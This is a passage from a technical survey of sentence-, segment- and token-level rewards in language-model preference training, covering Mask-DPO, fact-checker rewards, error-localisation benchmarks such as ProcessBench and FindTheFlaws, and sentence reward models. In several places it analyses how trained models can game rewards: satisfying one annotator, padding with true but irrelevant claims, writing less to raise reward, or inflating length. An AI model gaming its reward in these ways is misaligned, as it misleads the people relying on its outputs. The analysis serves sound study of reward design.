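With Claude as the judge, LLaMA-7B models trained on ordinary preferences had a win rate of 46.5 per cent against a fixed reference model. Training on edited pairs raised this to 51.2 per cent with one reward per response and 51.6 per cent with token rewards, and each of the three figures has a margin of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the edited pairs, and the 0.4 points from token rewards could be noise. CH-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with human marks, where most of the benefit came from learning from a full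 rewrite.

Even the first gain is somewhat uncertain, because the figure for ordinary preferences came from another project's training run, and a judge from the Claude family may favour text that resembles Claude-2's edits. Xu and colleagues also report that PPO with token rewards reached its best performance in two hours, while ordinary RLHF took four, but the two methods used different pairs as well as different rewards.

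Other researchers have created local differences by damaging good text. In *Precise RLAIF*, a Stanford student project, Peña (2025) had a language model worsen one random sentence in a response, five times for each of 1,000 responses. Training on pairs of original and worsened responses raised a very small model's win rate against its starting version from 68.5 to 75.2 per cent, according to an AI judge. But the model received these pairs as extra training after ordinary DPO, so the gain may come from the additional data. The planted faults may also differ from the model's own mistakes.

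### Hiding the wrong sentences from DPO

The clearest test of finer credit in text-only models is *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An AI annotator called ANAH-v2 marked each sentence in several answers to the same question as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the preferred one and the answer with the smallest share the rejected one. Preferred answers still contain false sentences and rejected answers contain true ones, so Gu and colleagues removed both from the loss:

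$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y^+} h(s) - \sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y^-} h(s)\Big]\Big)$$

If the answer about gases is the rejected one, training now lowers the probability of only its fourth sentence. The model still reads the other four as context.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without this mask. Both versions used the same sentence labels to select pairs, so the comparison changes credit assignment while keeping label granularity fixed. The table shows the results on 177 new questions. The last column comes from FactScore, a separate checker that splits text into single facts.

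| Training | True sentences | False sentences | Share of sentences true | Share of facts true (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask accounts for about a third of the total improvement on either measure. Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the false sentences and lost a few true ones. With the mask, the model wrote more true sentences than before training, which resembles the result for image descriptions. FactScore, a separate checker, provides weaker evidence. It found 5.9 true and 18.6 false facts per answer with the mask, compared with 5.7 true and 19.0 false without it. ANAH-v2 had chosen the training pairs, so a model could have learned to satisfy that annotator in particular.

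The masked model did say less when writing biographies, an unfamiliar task. True facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2 per biography and false ones from 31.6 to 15.2. The share of true facts rose from 30 to 39 per cent because the false ones fell faster. FactTune, an earlier method that applies ordinary DPO to pairs selected with FactScore, lost far fewer true facts when Gu and colleagues used it on the same Llama model. Its biographies had 15.9 true facts and 24.0 false ones, and the share of true facts was 38 per cent. It is unclear whether the mask caused the greater loss of true facts, because the two methods selected their pairs with different checkers and Gu and colleagues report no biography results for a version that differs only in the mask.

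The source of the responses mattered more than the mask. When another model wrote the responses in the pairs, masked training reached only 59.4 per cent on the labelling annotator's measure. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with access to a reference document and the rejected ones without it, the result was 39.4 per cent, worse than no training. Even correct responses therefore need to be ones that the model could plausibly write under the conditions in which people will use it.

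### Rewards from fact-checkers

Other projects reward factual accuracy with an AI verifier, which splits a response into claims, looks for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports each claim. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that one such verifier, VeriScore, can take several minutes to check a single response.

The same verdicts can lead to very different rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a coarse scheme that penalises a response if it contains any factual error. This reward is hard to game by adding true claims, but it favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, a response with five claims passes 77 per cent of the time and one with twenty passes 36 per cent of the time.

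*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead sums a reward over the claims in a response, with $1-\epsilon$ for each true claim and $-\epsilon$ for each false one. A claim with probability $p$ of being true adds $p - \epsilon$ to the expected reward, so the model gains from making a claim only when $p > \epsilon$. The sum is one number for the whole response, but training applies it only to the tokens that state claims. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model scores each sentence in a chain of reasoning as +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither.

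*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) combined sentence-level and whole-response feedback. GPT-3.5 checked each claim against Wikipedia, and a sentence counted as good only if all its claims were supported. The whole response counted as good if it scored well on a combined measure of accuracy and detail. Training used a method related to DPO that is easy to apply to single sentences because it needs only a good or bad label for each piece of text, not a pair of texts to compare.

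*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the model that Huang and Chen had released and confirmed that it improved on its starting version, with 19 per cent fewer unsupported claims and 6 per cent more supported ones. But when Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model themselves, using the sentence-level method without the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, its score fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen's own run without that data had not improved either, so the sentence-level loss was evidently not enough by itself.

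Amatya and colleagues trained five factuality methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One, FLAME, ranks whole responses by their share of supported claims and applies DPO, so it is a natural comparison for FactAlign.

| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | Other questions: supported claims | Other questions: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 19.9 | 61.8% |
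| FLAME (whole response) | 10.6 | 33.8% | 18.2 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign (sentence and response) | 11.7 | 34.3% | 18.1 | 59.8% |

Neither method significantly improved the share of supported claims, and finer-grained credit gave no visible advantage. These results are a reason to be cautious about published gains, but they do not settle whether granularity matters, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, updated only a small set of added weights, and often used less training than the original projects. They also did not include Mask-DPO.

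Their audit of VeriScore points to a problem for any method that penalises individual claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. If training penalised every rejected claim, about a third of the penalties would fall on claims that should have passed.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to limit this damage by giving uncertain verdicts less influence. They also use smaller units than sentences, because one sentence often contains both true and false facts. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into single facts and identifies the tokens that state each one. A verifier scores every fact from −1 to +1, then scores it again after a program has removed the most relevant evidence. If the score hardly changes, the first verdict probably didn't rest on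 that evidence, and it receives a low reliability weight $w$. The advantage for the fact's tokens is

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response and $r$ is the fact's first score. Take a well-supported fact with $r = 0.8$ in a poor response with $A = -1$. At $w = 0.9$ its tokens receive +0.62, so training reinforces the fact despite the poor response. At $w = 0.2$ they receive −0.64, close to the response's own advantage. The method thus moves between fine and coarse credit according to how much it trusts the verdict.

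Xie, Zheng and colleagues report better factuality in two 3-billion-parameter models. One possible weakness is that a fabricated claim may score low both with and without the evidence. The method would then treat the verdict on that claim as unreliable and remove most of the penalty.

Checking facts more finely also does not ensure that they are relevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a useless model could score very highly on both accuracy and detail. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36 to 46 per cent of the biographies from every method that answered at length, and their reward rose with the number of such claims. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses this by combining a check against the evidence with a list of key points for each question, so that the model earns credit for covering those points.

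## Can AI models find the faulty sentence, and does knowing it help them correct it?

Correcting a text takes two abilities, finding the error and repairing it, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Xiao and colleagues had a model rewrite faulty image descriptions, and the rewrites removed most errors when a detector had located them first but very few when it hadn't. Most tests of these abilities use chains of reasoning, because people agree more easily on which step of a calculation is wrong than on which sentence of an essay is.

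### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to maths problems ranging from primary-school exercises to Olympiad questions. A judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The test covers only the first error because later steps are hard to label. For example, if a solution arrives at x = 2 where x should be 3, the next steps may follow correctly from the wrong value.

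Annotators with doctoral-level maths supplied the labels, and they found the work hard even with a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30 per cent. Among the solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set, the first three annotators agreed on 48 per cent of the flawed ones and 80 per cent of the flawless ones.

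Results on this test are usually reported as the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The table lists them separately because a combined score hides false alarms. GSM8K is the set of primary-school problems.

| Judge | GSM8K: first error found | GSM8K: flawless solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 90.9% |
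| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| GPRM-14B | 62.3% | 93.4% | 72.5% | 78.3% |

The first four are general models from 2024. GPT-4o reported an error in about a third of the flawless Olympiad solutions, while o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in about 8 per cent. Nearly all of these models were better at accepting flawless solutions than at finding errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports this pattern.

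The last row comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model specifically to judge steps. In its November 2026 comparison, o1-mini has the highest average, 87.9 against 75.8 for GPRM-14B. The comparison includes no frontier model from that year, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

Some of the lower scores still reflect real skill. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculated that a judge could name the first wrong step 19 to 23 per cent of the time from its position alone, without reading the solution, depending on the problem set. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, scored 32 to 52 per cent.

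A 2023 test shows how much has changed since then. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) labelled the first mistake in 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best model tested, got only 53 per cent right with its best prompting method.

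von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 was right 64 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the task, and averaged 84 per cent across the five tasks. GPT-4 averaged 40 per cent in the same table. Training a model to reason made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found 50.8 per cent of the word-sorting mistakes and the ordinary version 2.8 per cent, but on object tracking they scored 83.8 and 82.9. All of these mistakes are PaLM 2's, and a current model's mistakes may well be harder to spot.

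Models score lower at finding errors in the runs of agents, which act over many steps using tools. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, asked directly, identified the first wrong step in an agent's run 28 per cent of the time. GPRM-14B, which they had trained only on maths, reached 54 per cent.

### Knowing that something is wrong

A judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested for this using long solutions, with expert descriptions of the errors in the flawed ones. Each judge classified a solution as correct or flawed and explained its verdict. A Claude model then checked whether the explanation matched the experts' description. The table shows results for 191 graduate-level science questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution.

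| Judge | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where it named the experts' error | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96 per cent of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. Every judge identified the right error much less often than it rejected the flawed solution. Part of that gap comes from the experts' labels. When Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side and told it which was which, it still agreed with the experts about the first error only 74 per cent of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

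Faulty reasoning that leads to a correct conclusion is especially hard to catch. Recchia and colleagues also collected explanations that gave the right verdict on a computer program but contained a mistake. The best AI judge, o3-mini, identified the mistake 24 per cent of the time, and human programmers did so 26 per cent of the time. Such cases, which would pass a whole-response check of the final answer, are common in difficult work. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5 per cent of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8 per cent of those for the harder Omni-MATH problems.

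A model that answers questions well may still be poor at checking someone else's answers. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found the two abilities related but not equivalent. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, for example, answered fairly well but was much weaker at finding faulty steps.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

Suppose a solution to a word problem assumes in its second step that a price includes tax. The assumption looks reasonable until the total in step six fails to match the question. A judge that reads forward and flags the first step it can't accept will flag step six. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that no rule based only on whether each step follows from the text before it can always detect the earlier point where the reasoning stops fitting together. They therefore also check whether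 each step can support the next one, then compare candidate steps to decide where the error began.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much seeing the later steps helps judges find the first error. Without those steps, judges located the error correctly in 49.2 per cent of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6 per cent and missed the error in 13.2 per cent. With them, judges chose the wrong step in only 15.7 per cent of cases, largely because they stopped penalising detours that turned out to be useful. A developer who labels finished responses can provide this context without generating more text. A judge that scores each sentence as the model writes it lacks this context unless the model first completes the response.

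In ordinary prose, it can be unclear which sentence a comment belongs to. For *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 writing instructors and four language models attach comments to whole sentences in 69 school essays. Pairs of comments on the same essay overlapped in 17.0 per cent of cases when both came from instructors, and in 18.0 per cent when one came from an instructor and the other from a model. By this measure, models agreed with instructors on which sentences to comment on about as often as instructors agreed with each other. But the instructors' comments covered 43 per cent of an essay on average, while those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each covered more than 80 per cent. Comments on that much of an essay give the writer little help in deciding where to start revising. The essays have no answer key, so the overlap measures agreement and not accuracy.

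### Repairing an error once its place is known

Tyen and colleagues tested correcting errors separately from finding them. A program took each of PaLM 2's flawed reasoning chains, deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, and had PaLM 2 rewrite that step differently and finish from there. In a second version, the program restarted the chain at a random step. The table shows the percentage of originally wrong answers that became right, and of originally right answers that became wrong.

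| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

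PaLM 2 fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers when it restarted from the true location of the error. This isolates the value of location unusually well, because the model received no explanation of the error and no hint about how to fix it.

Some right answers were lost even with the true location, because a chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer by luck, and a second attempt may be less lucky. Whether the procedure pays off therefore depends on how good the model already is. If a share $a$ of its object-tracking answers are right, the expected change is

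$$43.9\,(1-a) - 6.7\,a$$

percentage points, which is positive only while $a$ is below about 87 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent would rise to 68.6, but one that starts at 99 would fall to 92.8. The estimate of the losses is rough, as 6.7 per cent here means three answers out of 45.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated judges that located the error correctly only some of the time. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the judges were right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. In 2023 even GPT-4 fell short of that. With an average of 84 per cent, o3 would exceed that threshold, but Tyen and colleagues measured it with PaLM 2 making the corrections, and von Recum and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment.

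In a related test, they took correct chains of reasoning from nine open-weight reasoning models, inserted a wrong step or an invented fact, and let each model continue its own chain. In most settings, the models recovered almost every time without anyone pointing out the error. Recovery was easier because all nine models could already solve the problems, and some disruptions lengthened the reasoning by more than 200 per cent. Still, the results suggest that current models need less help with errors in their own work than PaLM 2 did.

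Other experiments varied the wording of the feedback. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, then criticises and revises it for up to four rounds. The researchers compared their normal feedback, which names the phrase to change and suggests how to change it, with generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" and with no feedback.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
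|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback gave the best results each time, but by a wide margin only on the reviews. It included both the location of the problem and a fix, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The models were GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, so the numbers are now out of date.

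In the same project, maths problems were a clear case where finding the error was the bottleneck. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 75.0 per cent. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points, even though that signal judged only the whole answer and didn't locate the error. The underlying difficulty, according to Tayal and colleagues, is that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. If a model has wrongly learned that carbon dioxide is the third most common gas in the air, asking it to reread its own answer won't help much.

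*LLMRefine* (2023) avoids relying on self-criticism by using a feedback model to pinpoint errors in a draft and a separate, general language model, prompted without examples, to rewrite it. The feedback can also be a single score or a yes-or-no verdict. Only the rewriting prompt changes with the type of feedback, so researchers can directly compare pinpointed errors with coarse feedback.

*RefineBench* (2025) makes a similar comparison with newer models. It checks responses against a list of requirements, then asks for a revision, either listing the unmet requirements or giving no guidance. Most of the 34 models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, did not improve substantially after five turns without guidance, though some improved on legal questions. An unmet requirement identifies what is missing from the response but not which sentence is at fault, so this is evidence about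 the effect of specific feedback more than the effect of knowing where the error is.

### When most of the flags are wrong

A checker that judges every sentence has many chances to be wrong. Suppose a text has 20 sentences, one of them false, and the checker catches 90 per cent of false sentences but wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. On average it flags $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ false sentences and $19 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ true ones. Only about a third of its flags are right, even though it judges 90 per cent of all sentences correctly.

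Those rates are realistic. Recchia and colleagues tested how well clinicians and models could identify flawed sentences in model-written arguments about surgery, using labels on which two experts had agreed. A majority vote of three other clinicians caught 90 per cent of the flawed sentences and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the correct ones. o3-mini caught 85 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 83 per cent and wrongly flagged 11 per cent. The comparison excluded sentences on which the experts disagreed, and including them would probably make the rates worse.

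The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are:

| False sentences out of 20 | False sentences flagged | True sentences flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |

The same checker is more useful on a draft with many errors than on one with few. Models can make enough errors on very hard problems for most of its flags to be right. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 780 of 1,860 steps wrong in solutions by that year's leading models to open-ended maths problems. At that error rate of 42 per cent, about 87 per cent of this checker's flags would be right. But as a model improves and its errors become rarer, a smaller share of the flags will be right unless the checker improves too. If one sentence in 20 were false, the checker could wrongly flag only about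 one true sentence in 200 for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

The harm done by wrong flags depends on how often rewriting makes a true sentence false. Suppose a model rewrites every flagged sentence and corrects 80 per cent of the false ones. If it also makes half of the flagged true sentences false, the number of false sentences in the text rises from 1 to an average of 1.23. If it makes only a tenth of them false, the average falls to 0.47. At about 38 per cent, the average stays at 1. A rewriting model that may reject a flag is therefore much safer than one that must change every flagged sentence.

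Training tolerates checker errors better in one respect, because it averages over many answers. If each flag subtracts one point and the checker's mistakes are random, a false sentence loses 0.9 points on average and a true one 0.1, so the reward still favors true sentences over false ones. But if unflagged sentences add no reward, each additional true sentence lowers the expected reward by 0.1, and the model can increase its reward by writing less.

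A whole-response verdict is safer when errors are rare and the whole result is easy to check, as with a program that has good tests. It can lead to a fresh attempt without telling the model to change any particular true sentence. It also gives the judge only one chance to raise a false alarm. The checker above, judging each sentence separately, would leave a text of 20 true sentences unflagged only 12 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Tyen and colleagues likewise found that models recognised flawless chains considerably less often when they checked step by step than when they gave one verdict on the whole chain. But a single verdict can also be a false alarm, as when o3-mini rejected 45 per cent of the correct science solutions.

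Developers can also use a whole-response judge first and a sentence checker second. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) points out that many feedback models criticise a response without first checking whether it needs revision. Suppose that, of 100 responses with 20 sentences each, 80 are flawless and 20 contain one false sentence. A checker that flags 90 per cent of false sentences and 10 per cent of true ones produces 18 right flags and 198 wrong ones if it reads every response. If it reads only the responses flagged by a whole-response judge with the same error rates, it produces about 16 right flags and 50 wrong ones. This removes three-quarters of the false alarms and misses about two more errors, provided that the judge and the checker don't tend to make the same mistakes.

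## Can sentence scores be derived from whole-response preferences, and when are they too fine?

Developers already have large collections of preferences between whole responses, but sentence labels are scarce and cost extra, so several research groups have tried to infer sentence scores from whole-response labels. With enough preference pairs, a reward model can learn which sentences tend to appear in losing responses. But the inference fails for features that always occur together. If a sentence naming carbon dioxide and a rambling final sentence always appeared together, no number of preferences would show which one the judges disliked.

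*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as multiple instance learning, in which a model learns to label single items from labels on groups of items. In the standard version, a group is faulty if at least one item in it is faulty. If a response passes, none of its sentences is faulty, but if it fails, any of them could be. Suppose 10 per cent of sentences are false, independently of each other. If a five-sentence response fails, the probability that any particular sentence in it is false rises from 10 to 24 per cent. If a 20-sentence response fails, it rises only to 11 per cent, because 88 per cent of responses that long would fail. Whole-response labels therefore provide much less information about each sentence when responses are long.

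*FRACTAL*, by Makhija and colleagues, also uses labels that give the proportion of faulty items in a group, and adds prior information about individual sentences. Across six datasets and four tasks, it reached at best 93 per cent of the performance of a model trained on a label for every sentence, using about a tenth of the labels. Using the inferred scores in RLHF improved question-answering performance by 6 per cent.

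### Building a sentence-level reward model

Preferences are harder to split into sentence scores than pass-or-fail labels, because nobody has specified how the quality of the sentences combines to determine the judge's choice. Qiu and colleagues have the reward model learn this along with the sentence scores.

They first divide each response into sentences with a model trained to segment text, because cutting at every full stop would break up decimals and function calls in code. A simple rule then splits any sentence that is still too long. A special token marks each boundary, and each sentence receives a difference reward, which is the score after it minus the score before it.

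The next step is to combine the sentence rewards into one score for the response. Since equal weights would reduce this to an ordinary whole-response score, Qiu and colleagues compute the weights with an attention mechanism. The reward model produces a vector $q$ at the end of the response and a vector $k_i$ at the end of each sentence $i$. If $\hat r_i$ is the reward for sentence $i$ and there are $n$ sentences, the weights and the combined score $G$ are

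$$w_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot k_j}}, \qquad G(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\hat r_i$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. They are meant to give a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response.

Finally, they fit $G$ to ordinary preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. To see how this trains the scores inside a response, write $r_i$ for the score at the end of sentence $i$ and $r_0$ for the score of the prompt alone. Rearranging the sum gives

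$$G(x,y) = w_n r_n - w_1 r_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\, r_i$$

An ordinary reward model learns only from $r_n$. Here, whenever two neighbouring weights differ, the score between them affects the predicted preference, so training adjusts that score too.

Suppose the rewards for the five sentences about gases are +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.2. With equal weights of 0.2, the response scores 0.04, about the same as an empty answer. With weights of 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.2, it scores −0.36. If judges usually reject answers with the error in the fourth sentence, the reward model can learn from their preferences to give that sentence more weight.

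When the reward model is used to train a policy, each sentence's weighted reward is assigned to its last token. Each token's credit includes all later rewards, and there is no value model, so the penalty for the fourth sentence still lowers the first sentence's credit.

### A comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model

Qiu and colleagues trained their reward models on 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the sentence-level model was more accurate than the whole-response model by 2.7 points on average and by 7.1 points on reasoning.

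They then used the reward models to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3, another AI model, compared its answers with the starting model's on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard. Because AI judges tend to rate long answers higher, AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if length gave neither side an advantage.

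| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval answer length | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 59.7% | 69.3% | 1,587 | 58.7% |
| Token | 60.9% | 73.6% | 2,105 | 63.8% |
| Whole-response model, split by sentence | 65.0% | 68.8% | 1,437 | 61.4% |
| Sentence model, summed to the response | 63.4% | 70.9% | 1,550 | 58.7% |
| Sentence | 71.5% | 75.7% | 1,447 | 63.0% |

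The fourth and fifth rows use the same reward model and differ only in where the rewards are given. Giving them at the end of each sentence raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.1 points. Replacing the whole-response reward model with the sentence-level one, while still giving a single reward, raised it by only 3.7 points. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding each sentence separately. In the experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, most of the gain came from better preference pairs.

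Qiu and colleagues conclude that a whole-response reward model gives sentences inaccurate scores that are of little use in training. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter model fit this conclusion, since splitting the reward model's score by sentence cut the average answer length from 467 to 219 and the raw win rate from 71.6 to 54.9 per cent. The third row doesn't support it for the 8-billion-parameter model, where splitting the score the same way raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points.

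Token rewards scored 0.8 points higher on Arena-Hard, but that is well within the sampling error of 500 prompts. The more important exception is the smaller model, where sentence rewards and their sum tied at a length-controlled win rate of 60.3 per cent, so rewarding each sentence separately did not improve that measure.

Token rewards also badly distorted the length of the smaller model's answers. On AlpacaEval, its answers averaged 2,190 in length with token rewards, 558 with sentence rewards and 467 with whole-response rewards. The model trained on token rewards gave answers nearly five times as long as the one trained on whole-response rewards, yet won slightly less often, even before any correction for length.

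### Where to cut the text

A sentence can contain several claims, and a token is often only part of a word. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, look for units between the two. They cut the text wherever the starting model is unsure what comes next, measured by the entropy of its prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

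Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ comes at position $t$. A new segment starts when $H_t$ exceeds a cutoff, set at 1.75. With natural logarithms, this is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. In the answer about gases, the model might be unsure which gas to name after "third comes", so a segment could start with "carbon". After "carbon", "dioxide" is easy to predict and would stay in the same segment. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave average segments of 10 to 22 tokens and worked much better than a cutoff of 1.5, which produced shorter segments.

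The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores has to predict the judge's preference. During policy training, each token gets an equal share of its segment's reward. Yin and colleagues compared several scoring units using the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini. The win rates in the table are against a version of GPT-4, so they are not comparable with those of Qiu and colleagues.

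| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

Yin and colleagues got the opposite result on length from Qiu and colleagues. Among their trained versions, sentence rewards produced the longest answers and token rewards the shortest. Sentence rewards also did slightly worse than whole-response rewards after controlling for length. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they also split sentences at commas, colons and semicolons, so their units are closer to clauses, and their reward model scores each unit directly instead of taking the difference between two scores.

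That second difference may explain much of the disagreement. As with per-sentence rewards, adding a constant to every segment's reward favours longer or shorter answers, depending on the constant's sign. Preferences can't determine that constant here, because the reward model fits them with the *average* of the segment scores, while policy training maximises their *sum*. Adding 0.1 to every segment's score wouldn't change any predicted preference, but it would add 3 points to an answer with 30 segments and only 1 point to an answer with 10. Difference rewards avoid this because subtracting one score from another removes any constant they share.

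Yin and colleagues deal with the problem by normalising the rewards, because segments early in a response tend to have different scores from those near the end. They estimate the mean and spread of scores at each relative position, then subtract that mean from each score and divide by the spread. Without this step, answers averaged 2,446 characters and the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6 per cent, barely above the untrained model. Using a single mean and spread for all positions was no better.

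Answer length also depends heavily on how a developer scales and spreads the reward within a segment. With the same segments, putting the whole reward on one token gave answers of 2,666 characters, dividing it equally among the tokens gave 2,257, and repeating the full reward on every token gave 1,795. Token rewards do risk making answers too long, as they did in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, but scoring small units doesn't always have this effect.

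As in the 8-billion-parameter comparison, most of the benefit came from rewarding each segment separately. Averaging the segment scores into one reward for the response gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.2 per cent, practically the same as an ordinary reward model. When an ordinary reward model scored the segments, the answers shrank to 691 characters and the win rate fell to 14.4 per cent, below its starting value.

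Segment rewards also did best on two other models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a version of Phi-3.1, though Yin and colleagues didn't test sentence rewards on those. Token rewards beat whole-response rewards on both. On Llama 3, the length-controlled win rates were 21.2 per cent for whole-response rewards, 23.8 for token rewards and 25.1 for segment rewards.

### The case against splitting further

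Even if sentence rewards work better than one reward per response, *S2T-RLHF* (July 2026) argues that smaller units are not necessarily better still. A preference is a noisy judgement of a complete response, so dividing it among hundreds of tokens requires distinctions that the judge never made. Tokens that happen to affect the reward model's score can then receive large rewards.

As a rough example, suppose a reward model estimates the effect of any edit on its score with an error of about 0.2. If a false sentence lowers the score by 1, the error is a fifth of the effect. If the sentence has 20 tokens, the effect averages 0.05 per token, and an error of 0.2 is four times as large. The error may be smaller for smaller edits, but it won't necessarily shrink as fast as the effect.

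The proposed method divides a response's reward in two stages. The first stage estimates how strongly the reward depends on each sentence. A program makes up to three altered copies of the response, each missing a different word from that sentence, and the reward model scores each copy. A rule based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide a joint gain fairly, then gives every sentence a positive share of the reward, to keep one striking sentence from taking nearly all of it. In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

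The shares then adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-m) + m\,\text{clip}(s_t/\bar s)\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the share of token $t$, $\bar s$ is the average share, and the clip keeps their ratio within fixed limits. The number $m$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the shares can change the original advantage.

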